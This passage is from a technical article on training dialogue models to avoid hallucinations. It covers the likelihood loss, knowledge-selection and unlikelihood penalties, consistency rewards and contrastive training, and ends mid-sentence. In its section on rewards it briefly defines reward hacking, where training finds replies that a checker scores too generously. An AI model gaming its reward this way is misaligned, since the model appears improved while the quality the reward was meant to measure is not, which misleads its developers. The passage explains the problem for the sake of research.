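# Training dialogue models to respect facts: added loss terms, rewards and their limits

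## How dialogue models are trained and why they state falsehoods

A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that reads a conversation and writes the next turn. Nearly all dialogue models are built on a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train this network largely by having it imitate human writing, which makes its replies fluent but not necessarily true. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example, in which a user names the French footballer Thierry Henry, born in 1977, as an all-time favourite. BART, a 400-million-parameter network trained on human conversations, replies that Henry "was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams".

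Researchers use the term hallucination for a statement presented as fact that is false or that the evidence given to the model does not support. This evidence can be a Wikipedia sentence, a database record or a short description of the character the model is meant to play. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to reduce hallucinations by adding penalties, rewards and constraints to the training objective that depend on whether a reply agrees with the evidence. These additions are needed because of how the standard objective works.

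### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x$ for the context (the conversation so far, plus any evidence that the developer places in front of it) and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a reply of $T$ tokens. The model has a large set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. It computes a probability for each token given the context and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole reply is the product:

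$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

For each training example the developers take the reply that a human wrote, compute

$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and adjust $\theta$ so that this number falls. It is the likelihood loss, or cross-entropy. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the human reply a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. The same formula serves in pretraining, where the text is an enormous general corpus, and in fine-tuning, where it is a smaller set of conversations. Dividing the loss by $T$ and taking the exponential gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing at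 each step. Lower is better, though the comparison only makes sense between models that split text into the same tokens.

The formula contains no term for the evidence or for the world. Both come in only through whatever the human happened to write. A small example, with invented numbers and one token per word, shows what follows from this. A user asks for Henry's year of birth, and a half-trained model assigns these probabilities to three possible replies:

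| Reply | Probability of each word | Probability of the reply | Cost, $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1977 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9, 0.10 | 0.0189 | 3.97 |
| He was born in 1931 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.00945 | 4.66 |
| Born he was in 1977 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.5, 0.6, 0.10 | 0.00003 | 10.41 |

The fluent false reply has less than half the loss of the clumsy true one, which means the model is 315 times as likely to produce it. Suppose the human reply in the training data is the one in the top row. Doubling the probability of "1977" lowers the loss by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and so does doubling the probability of "born". The loss therefore gives the year no extra weight, even though, as Shuster and colleagues point out, a single wrong token can make an otherwise right reply wrong. If the human had written "1931", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "1931" instead.

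Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this argument about models that summarise news in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They wrote that training for word-level likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to its source, and that a text that conflicts with the source can still have a respectable likelihood. Their annotators checked the models' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinated content in more than 70% of them. The training data also contributed to that figure. The target summaries were sentences by BBC journalists, who often added things they knew from elsewhere. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, report that 76.9% of these human summaries contained material the article did not support, so a model that imitated the journalists perfectly would have hallucinated about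 as often as the real models did. The target responses in dialogue datasets also contain unsupported material.

Li and colleagues list exposure bias as a further cause. During training, the model always predicts the next token from text written by a human. In use, it continues from the words it has just produced, including any mistakes, which it never had to do in training.

### Whether imitation favours the truth at all

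True statements fit together and errors mostly do not, so a model might still come to favor the truth on its own. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

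With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution the higher probability in 59.0% of pairs, a modest preference. This preference vanished when the errors all followed one false rule. Scores across four model sizes then ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, falling below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters stayed within one percentage point of 50%. The model strongly favored the consistent falsehoods once they outnumbered the correct solutions. It gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when falsehoods made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

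One consistent rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception. It lost ground to the correct answer (55.6% for the truth), and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The idea in the title, that truth wins because it compresses better, failed in both experiments designed to establish it. Krestnikov tested small models on school mathematics and draws no conclusions about commercial systems. Still, the result is what one would expect from the formula, since scattered errors partly cancel, while the likelihood loss does not distinguish a fact from a misconception that many people share and phrase alike.

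Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a model trained on error-free text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if its probabilities are well calibrated. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

### Faithfulness and factuality

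A response can be false or unsupported by the evidence, and a training term aimed at one of these faults can miss the other. Faithfulness means that the evidence supplied to the model supports the response, whether or not that evidence is true. Factuality means that the response is true of the world, which in practice means that it agrees with a reference source such as Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document in the model's input places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the games took place according to the document. The answer "Mars" is faithful but false, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful.

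In some conversations, only faithfulness applies. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that is playing a character with two cats and tells a user that it has no pets. The character is fictional, so the reply can't be checked against facts about the world, but it still contradicts the character's description.

A penalty for disagreeing with the evidence therefore pushes a model towards "Mars". This is the right behaviour if the evidence is a shop's current price list and the model's knowledge is two years old, but if the evidence is an incorrect web page retrieved by a search engine, the model has learned to repeat the error.

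The literature also sorts hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but authors disagree on what the words mean. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that the source does not contain. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. Their dialogue example of the intrinsic kind is a chatbot that has read a sentence about Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal and says it likes "Roger Nadal". Bang and colleagues instead define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the term in much the same way. Kalai and colleagues count contradictions of either the training data or external reality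 as extrinsic.

These definitions can classify the same word differently. One of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not mentioned in the source article. By their definition, "2016" is a factual extrinsic hallucination. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, class anything that the supplied text does not support as an intrinsic hallucination, which would include "2016". By the definitions of Kalai and colleagues, it is not a hallucination, because it contradicts neither the prompt nor reality. Agnimo and colleagues warn that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

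Bang and colleagues would also not count it as a hallucination if a model whose training text ended in September 2023 named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, and so not factual, but it agrees with the training text. The broader usage, in which any false statement of fact counts as a hallucination, is more common in work on training objectives, so readers always have to check whether an experiment measured falsehood or lack of support.

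### Wizard of Wikipedia

Training for faithfulness requires conversations with a record of the evidence behind each reply. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a dataset, which later researchers have used heavily. Crowdworkers chatted in pairs. One, the apprentice, played a curious learner and saw no documents. The other, the wizard, saw about 61 candidate sentences from Wikipedia before each turn. These came from the opening paragraphs of articles that a search system had found for the last two turns, and from the first ten sentences of the article on the chosen topic. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the reply, or on an option for "no sentence used" (6.2% of turns), and then wrote the reply, with instructions to be engaging and not just parrot the source.

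The dataset is valuable because it records which sentence the wizard clicked. In a chat about lifeguards, for example, the wizard selected a sentence stating that some lifeguard services also carry out mountain rescues, then told the apprentice they had heard this. Anyone who trains a model on that turn has the conversation, the human reply and the exact sentence that the reply should agree with.

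The collection holds 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, such as commuting and Gouda cheese. Dinan and colleagues divided the test conversations into Test Seen, which has 965 new conversations on 533 topics that also occur in the training data, and Test Unseen, which has 968 conversations on 58 topics that do not. A model that draws on facts learned during training can do well on Test Seen but worse on Test Unseen, where it has to use the evidence.

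### A first auxiliary loss

The most direct way to alter training is to keep the likelihood loss and add something to it:

$$L = L_{\text{likelihood}} + w \cdot L_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The added part is an auxiliary loss and $w$ is its weight. Dinan and colleagues used one to teach a model which evidence to pick. Their end-to-end model reads the conversation and all the candidate sentences, gives each candidate $k$ a share of attention $a_k$ (the shares sum to 1), takes the sentence with the largest share, and writes a reply from that sentence and the conversation. With the likelihood loss alone, the model gets no direct instruction about the choice of sentence. The added term supplies it. If the wizard clicked on sentence $k^*$, then

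$$L_{\text{knowledge}} = -\log a_{k^*}, \qquad L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{likelihood}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{knowledge}}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Dividing by $1-\lambda$ does not move the minimum and turns this into the general form, with $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 means $w = 1$, and a $\lambda$ of 0.9 means $w = 9$.

At the minimum of the combined loss, any further small reduction in the auxiliary loss would raise the likelihood loss by $w$ times as much, where $w$ is the weight on the auxiliary loss. With $w$ near zero, the model learns almost entirely by imitation. With a very large $w$, it becomes good at choosing sentences but may lose some of its ability to write a natural reply, because one set of parameters serves both purposes. No formula gives the right value. Developers try several and keep the one that does best on held-out conversations, so their choice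 depends on what they measure.

In this case the two aims mostly helped each other:

| End-to-end model, choosing its own evidence | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, seen topics | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity, unseen topics | 103.6 | 97.3 |
| Chose the wizard's sentence, seen topics | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Chose the wizard's sentence, unseen topics | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| Word overlap of chosen and correct sentence, unseen topics | 25.9 | 22.8 |

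Dinan and colleagues conclude that the term improves the model on every metric. That holds for their measurements of the reply, but not for all their measurements of sentence selection. On unfamiliar topics, the model with the term chose the right sentence slightly more often, but its choices overlapped less with the right sentence on average (bottom row). Even with the term, it picked the wizard's sentence only about one time in seven on those topics. Some of the misses may be harmless, since several of the 61 candidates can suit a conversation equally well. But when the researchers gave the model the correct sentence, perplexity on seen topics dropped from 63.5 to 23.1, so selection was a bottleneck. A system with a separately trained selector also reached a lower perplexity (46.5) than the joint model with its auxiliary loss.

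A more basic limitation is that $L_{\text{knowledge}}$ depends on which sentence the model chose, not on how the reply uses it. Dinan and colleagues examined conversations with their knowledge-using generators and found that the models copied long fragments of Wikipedia and were generally accurate, but sometimes got a date, a name or a word wrong. One generated the claim that Granny Smith apples had grown in Asia and Europe for thousands of years, which is true of apples in general but not of that variety. A training term has to compare the reply itself with the evidence to penalise such errors.

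### Where a fact can enter training

Developers can bring facts to bear on a model at three points, and the knowledge-selection term acts at one of them. The simplest point is the input, where a developer adds a retrieved document to $x$ and leaves the likelihood loss unchanged. Shuster and colleagues did this with BART on Wizard of Wikipedia and had researchers from their own laboratory judge 100 replies per system on unseen topics. The judges found hallucinations in 68.2% of replies without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% with it, depending on the system's design. This gain required no change to the loss function, so developers who propose a new loss should probably have to show that it improves on retrieval alone. But a model may not use the documents it is given. When the researchers gave their best system 25 documents instead of 5, its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, and Li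 and colleagues cite evidence that large pretrained models tend to rely too much on what they absorbed in pretraining and too little on their input.

Developers can also apply a loss to fixed replies that exist before training starts. These may be human replies, as in Wizard of Wikipedia, or deliberately bad ones that the model should learn to avoid. This method takes little compute and is stable, because the probability of a given string changes smoothly with $\theta$ and ordinary gradient descent applies. Exposure bias remains a problem, since training corrects only the errors in those replies, which may differ from the errors the model makes.

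The remaining option is a reward on the model's own output. The model writes a reply, a checker (a program or second model that decides whether the reply agrees with the evidence) gives it a score $r(x, y)$, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. In symbols, the developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

where $y$ now comes from the model and no longer from a dataset. This addresses the errors that the model really makes. It also makes everything depend on the checker, because training will find replies that the checker scores too generously just as readily as it finds good ones. Raising the score without improving the thing it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

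### What the experiments measure

Perplexity, the standard metric, measures resemblance to human replies, so it has the same weakness as the likelihood loss. Researchers therefore add metrics that take the evidence into account, but each has its own reliability problems.

Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the evidence sentence that the human used. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that occur in the sentence and the share of the sentence's words that occur in the reply. On familiar topics, BART scored 17.7 without evidence, 26.0 with retrieved documents and 61.2 with the correct sentence. The human replies scored 35.9. People paraphrase facts and add other conversation, so a score far above theirs is a sign of copying.

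The entailment rate is the share of replies that an entailment classifier labels as implied by the evidence. The classifier labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference (NLI). For the character who has two cats but replies that they have no pets, it should output "contradiction". Like Knowledge F1, the entailment rate measures faithfulness to the evidence, so neither metric can be used to detect errors in the evidence itself.

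Claim precision suits longer replies, which mix true and false statements. A language model splits the reply into separate factual claims, a checker compares each with reference texts, and the score is the share of claims that the texts support. When the reference is Wikipedia, the score serves as an estimate of factuality. A reply that makes only one safe claim gets a perfect score, so the long-answer task in *HalluLens* combines precision with the number of supported claims relative to a fixed quota, which Agnimo and colleagues set at 32.

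## Unlikelihood training against contradictions

If developers have examples of replies a model should not give, they can add a loss that lowers the probability of those replies. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used this method to stop dialogue models from contradicting the character they play or their own earlier turns. The loss acts on the words of the reply, unlike the knowledge-selection term.

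### Persona consistency

The evidence here is a persona, a description of a character in four or five short sentences such as "I have two cats". The personas come from Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers each played an assigned persona and got to know one another. A reply meets the condition if it contradicts none of the persona's sentences, so even "How are you today?" is acceptable. The condition in Wizard of Wikipedia is stricter because the reply should use the evidence.

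In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated consistency as an NLI task, comparing the reply with each persona sentence in turn and looking for the label "contradiction". This misses a reply that conflicts with two persona sentences together but with neither alone. They also used "contradiction" more loosely than a logician would. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as a contradiction because the same character is unlikely to say both.

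Their dataset, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 training pairs. Crowdworkers summarised each of 10,832 persona sentences as a triple, for example (I, have_pet, dog). The researchers then matched lines of conversation to the triples automatically and derived the label of each pair by rule:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the speaker's chess tournaments | "I like to play chess" | Same triple | Entailment |
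| "My vehicle is older model car" | "I have pets" | Unrelated facts | Neutral |
| The speaker does not enjoy preparing food | The speaker likes to cook | Opposite relations | Contradiction |
| "Height is missing from my stature" | "I am 7 foot tall" | Opposite attributes | Contradiction |
| "I have a brother and 3 sisters" | "I have a brother and four sisters" | Changed number | Contradiction |

The rules mislabel some pairs. When three crowdworkers checked each pair in the test set, a majority confirmed only 4,041 of the 5,700 labeled contradictions, or 71%. The same rules produced the roughly 110,000 contradictions in the training set, which did not go through that check, so a fair number of them are probably not contradictions.

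Li, Roller and colleagues turned these pairs into training examples for a model that writes replies, using the first sentence as the context and the second as the reply. Replies from pairs labelled entailment or neutral go into a set of wanted replies, $D^+$, and those from pairs labelled contradiction go into a set of unwanted replies, $D^-$.

### The penalty and its gradient

Wanted replies get the ordinary likelihood loss. For an unwanted reply $y^-$, every token adds a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives it:

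$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{likelihood}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{unlikelihood}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. The penalty on an unwanted token shrinks as the token becomes less probable, from 2.30 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.01. Reversing the sign of the likelihood loss would be a cruder way to discourage a reply, and the reversed loss would have no minimum, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

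*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the formula to reduce repetition. In its tests, 43% of the short word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Training against repetition only requires knowing which word to avoid, since almost any other word is an improvement. Contradictions are different, as can be seen from the gradient.

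Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score $a_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores: $p_i = e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. Let $c$ be the unwanted token. One step of gradient descent on $-\log(1-p_c)$ changes the scores in proportion to

$$\Delta a_c = -\,p_c, \qquad \Delta a_i = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\; p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

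The other tokens' scores rise by a total of $p_c$, which is how much the unwanted token's score falls. How much each one gains depends on how probable it already was.

Suppose a persona includes the line "I have two cats" and a user asks about pets. Dialogue NLI has no rule that makes dogs contradict cats, since a person can own both, so suppose also that the cats are the character's only pets. In this invented example, the model has written "I have two" and gives "cats" a probability of 0.3, "dogs" 0.5 and "horses" 0.2. The table shows how much each score changes after a step of size 1 with $\alpha = 1$.

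| Next word | Probability | Penalty on "dogs" alone | Penalty on "dogs" plus likelihood loss for "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| dogs | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| horses | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, "cats" rises to 0.425 and "dogs" falls to 0.318, but the equally false "horses" rises to 0.256. Repeating very small steps until "dogs" reaches 0.05 leaves "cats" at 0.70 and "horses" at 0.25, still above its starting value. If the model had begun with "horses" at 0.3 and "cats" at 0.2, the same procedure would have ended with "horses" at 0.70. The penalty contains no information about which of the remaining words is true, so it amplifies the model's existing preference among them. In real training, the words share parameters, so the scores will not follow this path exactly, but they will move in the same direction.

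The last column shows the effect of adding a wanted reply. If the training data also contain "I have two cats" as the right answer in the same context, the likelihood loss pushes "horses" down by as much as the penalty pushes it up. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues showed that, in general, when both losses apply at the same position, the remaining words gain only if the unwanted word has a probability above $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$. "Dogs" is exactly at this threshold. All the information about the truth comes from the wanted reply, but Li, Roller and colleagues do not require every unwanted reply to be paired with a wanted one in the same context.

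The unlikelihood loss also penalises every word of the unwanted reply. In "I have two dogs", it penalises "I", "have" and "two" as well as "dogs", although the true reply also needs the first three words. Later work applies the same penalty only to the false span.

### Results on prepared sentences

Li, Roller and colleagues took a Transformer they had pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and compared fine-tuning it with and without the penalty. The context was a single sentence from Dialogue NLI in the simpler of two tests, and a persona and a Persona-Chat conversation in the harder one. They gave each model a wanted and an unwanted reply and counted how often the wanted one had the lower perplexity. They also measured perplexity on ConvAI2, the version of Persona-Chat from a 2018 competition, to see whether the model could still predict ordinary human replies.

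| | One sentence, likelihood only | One sentence, with penalty | Full dialogue, likelihood only | Full dialogue, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Neutral reply preferred to contradiction | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity on ConvAI2 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

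The ordinary model ranked the neutral reply above the contradiction only 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because, as Li, Roller and colleagues suggest, a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts. The penalty raised the figure to 78% and made ConvAI2 perplexity only slightly worse.

Nearly all of this improvement came from making contradictions less likely. Neutral replies also became slightly less likely, as did replies that follow from the context. For entailing pairs matched only through their triples, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6, even though training used such pairs as examples of wanted replies.

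After a speaker said they did not like running, unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. The pattern reversed when the speaker did like running, so the model had not simply learned to avoid one of the two sentences. It had more trouble with numbers. After a speaker said they had spent 12 years in real estate, the perplexity of a near-copy of that sentence with "fifteen" in place of 12 rose only from 3.1 to 17.6. Perplexity is averaged over the whole sentence, so one wrong word among many right ones has little effect on it.

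The gains were smaller in full dialogues. The trained model ranked neutral replies above contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8% (the paper's running text gives 37.4%), but still ranked the contradiction higher in three cases out of ten. The full-dialogue test is more relevant because a deployed model has to find the one persona sentence that matters among everything else in its context.

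Neither test required the model to write a reply. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, called the work a preliminary study that "did not measure actual generations or contradiction rates". This gap is serious because a model that has learned to rank "cats" above "dogs" when shown both may still write "horses" in its own reply. The same rules also produced the contradictions in the training and test data, so the model had seen their type before. Li, Roller and colleagues used human raters to assess repetition and word choice, but not contradictions.

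### Contradictions in generated replies

Later researchers did look at what models write after unlikelihood training, and their results conflict.

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) used yes-or-no questions to test for contradictions in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. For example, after the model says "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", the user asks "Are you in North Carolina?" or "Aren't you in South Carolina?" The researchers collected the ten most likely replies and used a classifier to sort them into yes and no. They fine-tuned a chatbot of about 3 billion parameters on questions of the same kind, with and without the unlikelihood penalty. Without it, 41% of all candidate replies were consistent when the right answer was yes, and 76% when it was no. With the penalty at $\alpha = 10$, the figures rose to 88% and 91%.

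However, the penalty reduced the share of ten-reply lists with at least one consistent reply from practically all to between 90% and 94%. For up to a tenth of the questions, then, all ten candidates were inconsistent, and a filter that discards contradictions would have had nothing left to choose from. The penalty seems to have made the model more decisive, even when it was mistaken.

Open-ended replies are a harder test. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on DECODE, a dataset by Nie and colleagues in which crowdworkers continued existing conversations with a line that contradicts something said earlier. Following a procedure from *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), the model then wrote its own replies to DECODE conversations, and a separately trained classifier checked them for contradictions. The classifier labelled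 79.3% of the ordinary model's replies as free of contradiction, and 92.3% after unlikelihood training. Word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation did not change. Using a classifier to pick the best of several candidate replies from the ordinary model gave 87.0%.

Adolphs and colleagues' own loss did better still, at 96.5%. It draws one token at random from the model's most probable alternatives and pushes the unwanted token's score below that token's score. They note an earlier argument that unlikelihood can promote undesired tokens, but their loss does not remove the problem. In the cats example, it would draw "cats" as the better alternative six times out of ten and "horses" the other four. They acknowledge that the method assumes the model is already good enough to supply reasonable alternatives.

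These percentages depend on a classifier, which can be misleading. Nie and colleagues used their contradiction detector to choose among several replies from a chatbot. The share of contradictory replies fell from 29.0% to 1.1% according to the same detector, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% according to human judges. Using one detector both to choose and to grade replies is the worst case, and the classifier in the CRINGE experiment had no part in the unlikelihood training. Still, the true improvement there could be a good deal smaller than 13 points.

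The least encouraging result comes from *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), which used human raters to study chatbots in a fantasy role-playing game. These chatbots often confuse their own character with their partner's. For instance, a bot playing a kitchen helper tells a hunter that it is "just a poor hunter trying to make a living". The researchers applied unlikelihood training to the model's own replies, penalising the words that led a classifier to attribute a reply to the wrong character.

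| | Replies with mistaken identity, human raters | Replies in character, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, short context | 6.45% | 87.61% |
| Ordinary model, long context | 7.35% | 87.71% |
| Unlikelihood, top token only | 7.13% | 87.48% |
| Unlikelihood, all tokens | 10.51% | 88.07% |
| Classifier re-ranks finished replies | 5.56% | 92.09% |
| Classifier also guides the writing | 4.27% | 92.78% |

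The stronger version of the penalty increased the error it was meant to reduce, although results improved slightly by the classifier's measure. Mistaken identity is only one kind of contradiction, and the training signal came from an imperfect classifier, so this does not refute the results on DECODE. But it does show that penalising a model's own mistakes does not guarantee fewer of them. Filtering worked better here. In the original Dialogue NLI study, too, a re-ranker reduced the contradictions that human judges found in a chatbot's lines from 25% to 16%, without changing the chatbot's training.

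*BoB* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies unlikelihood training only to a second decoder, which revises a draft reply to fit the persona. Because this decoder doesn't take the user's question as input, it could be trained without labelled dialogue, on about 130,000 contradictions from a general NLI dataset. Song and colleagues report that human raters found the replies more consistent than those of strong baselines, though the comparison tests the new architecture and the penalty together. *MoCoRP* (2025) still cites BoB, Dialogue NLI and DECODE as prior work on persona consistency.

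### Rewarding consistency instead

A reward on the model's own output avoids the trouble with "horses", because it applies to whatever the model writes. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained a model on Persona-Chat in this way, by reinforcement learning. For a persona with sentences $f_1, \dots, f_m$, an entailment classifier trained on Dialogue NLI scores the finished reply $y$:

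$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[P_{\text{entail}}(f_j, y) - \beta\, P_{\text{contradict}}(f_j, y)\big], \qquad \beta = 2$$

With five persona sentences and a classifier that assigns its labels with full confidence, the reply "I have two cats" gets a reward of 0.2 because it restates one of the five sentences. A reply that contradicts one sentence gets −0.4, whether it mentions dogs or horses, and a neutral reply gets 0. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, the reward directly favours the true answer.

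It also favours a character that recites its persona and ignores the user. Mesgar and colleagues therefore gave $R_1$ a weight of only 0.4 in the total reward. They divided the rest among similarity to the user's last message (0.16), fluency measured by a language model (0.22) and the absence of repeated words (0.22).

Seven human judges rated 100 replies generated by the model before and after this training. The share of replies that agreed with the persona rose from 43.71% to 52.71%, and contradictions fell from 17.71% to 14.00%, a modest gain on a small sample. The judges rated the replies as no less fluent or coherent than before.

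The classifier barely detected the drop in contradictions, measuring 1.82% before training and 1.75% after. These are percentages of pairs of a reply and a persona sentence, so they are not directly comparable with the judges' figures. But even if every contradiction had occurred in a different reply, 1.82% of pairs would amount to no more than about 9% of replies, half the judges' figure. A reward cannot discourage contradictions that the classifier misses, which is probably why the training did more to make the model mention its persona than to stop it from contradicting that persona. Mesgar and colleagues found that avoiding the remaining errors often required common sense. In one example, the character does not believe in God and his wife has left him. After training, the model had him say that he likes to go to church to sing with his wife.

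## Contrastive training against false facts

A model that contradicts its persona has failed to use text in its input, but many factual questions come with no such text. When a user asks where Thierry Henry grew up, a dialogue model without a search tool has to recall the answer from its parameters. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) designed a training term for this situation in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*. Their method, MixCL, takes a true sentence from Wikipedia, replaces a name or phrase in it with a wrong one, and lowers the probability of the wrong words only. They trained and tested it on Wizard of Wikipedia, but at test time the model received only the conversation, without the Wikipedia sentences.

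### An audit of BART's errors

Sun and colleagues first had three experts label 200 replies that BART generated for Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The experts classed 24% of the replies as non-factual and 27% as irrelevant.

| Group | Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | False statement | 11.5% | Deer hunting is illegal in the United States |
| Non-factual | Wrong date, place or name | 9% | *Jane Eyre* came out in 1891 (it was 1847) |
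| Non-factual | Ambiguous statement | 3.5% | Rap lyrics come "in rhyme or in punctuation" |
| Irrelevant | Fact that does not fit the conversation | 14.5% | The history of football, when the user asked how many teams the NFL has |
| Irrelevant | Confusion of similar things | 6.5% | Leonardo DiCaprio is a composer born in 15th-century Rome |
| Irrelevant | Vague fact after "I don't know" | 6% | |

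Sun and colleagues call the first group intrinsic hallucinations and the second extrinsic, giving those terms yet another meaning. Their total of 51% is hard to compare with other hallucination rates because it includes replies that are true but irrelevant, and because they classify the DiCaprio reply, which is plainly false, as irrelevant. They used the audit to design their method, choosing to swap names and dates because the replies got these wrong, and whole phrases because the replies contained stray fragments.

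### Choosing the false statements

Contrastive learning trains a model to separate a right example, the positive, from wrong ones, the negatives. In its usual form, the model gives each example a score $s$, and the loss for one positive and $M$ negatives is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{s_i^-}}$$

A negative with a very low score adds almost nothing to the denominator, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, which are wrong examples to which the model gives a high score.

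In MixCL, the positive is a Wikipedia sentence that suits the conversation, such as the one the wizard clicked on. Some negatives are other Wikipedia sentences that resemble the conversation, found by a keyword search (TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight). Others are statements the model generates, after an NLI program removes those that the positive sentences already cover. Each positive gets eight negatives.

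Neither filter tests whether a statement is true. Wikipedia sentences are usually true, and the model may write something correct about Henry that the chosen sentence does not mention. Swapping a span makes most, but not all, of these statements false. If the positive gives Henry's birthplace as Paris and a retrieved sentence names the exact suburb, training on the swapped version penalises the better answer. Developers of search engines have the same problem with "false negatives", relevant passages that a dataset labels irrelevant. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find and relabel them, which raised the scores of two retrieval models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on a standard benchmark.

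The best source of negatives is also unclear. According to *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), search models quickly learn to reject negatives written by a language model, while negatives mined from real documents stay difficult throughout training. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports more success with model-written negatives in code completion. Negatives that fooled more of the judge models provided more of the training signal, and those on which the judges disagreed gave the largest gain per example.

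### The mixed loss

To build a training example, MixCL marks spans in both the positive and the negative, using one program to find names, dates and places and another to find grammatical phrases. It then replaces a random span in the positive with a span of the same type from the negative. In Sun and colleagues' example, the positive is "He was born and raised in Paris" and the negative places Henry's birth in Montreal. The result is "He was born and raised in Montreal, Quebec, Canada".

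Let $\tilde z_j$ be the tokens of this mixed sentence and $p_j$ the probability of each one given the conversation and the tokens before it. The label $\phi_j$ is 1 for tokens from the positive and 0 for swapped tokens. The loss is

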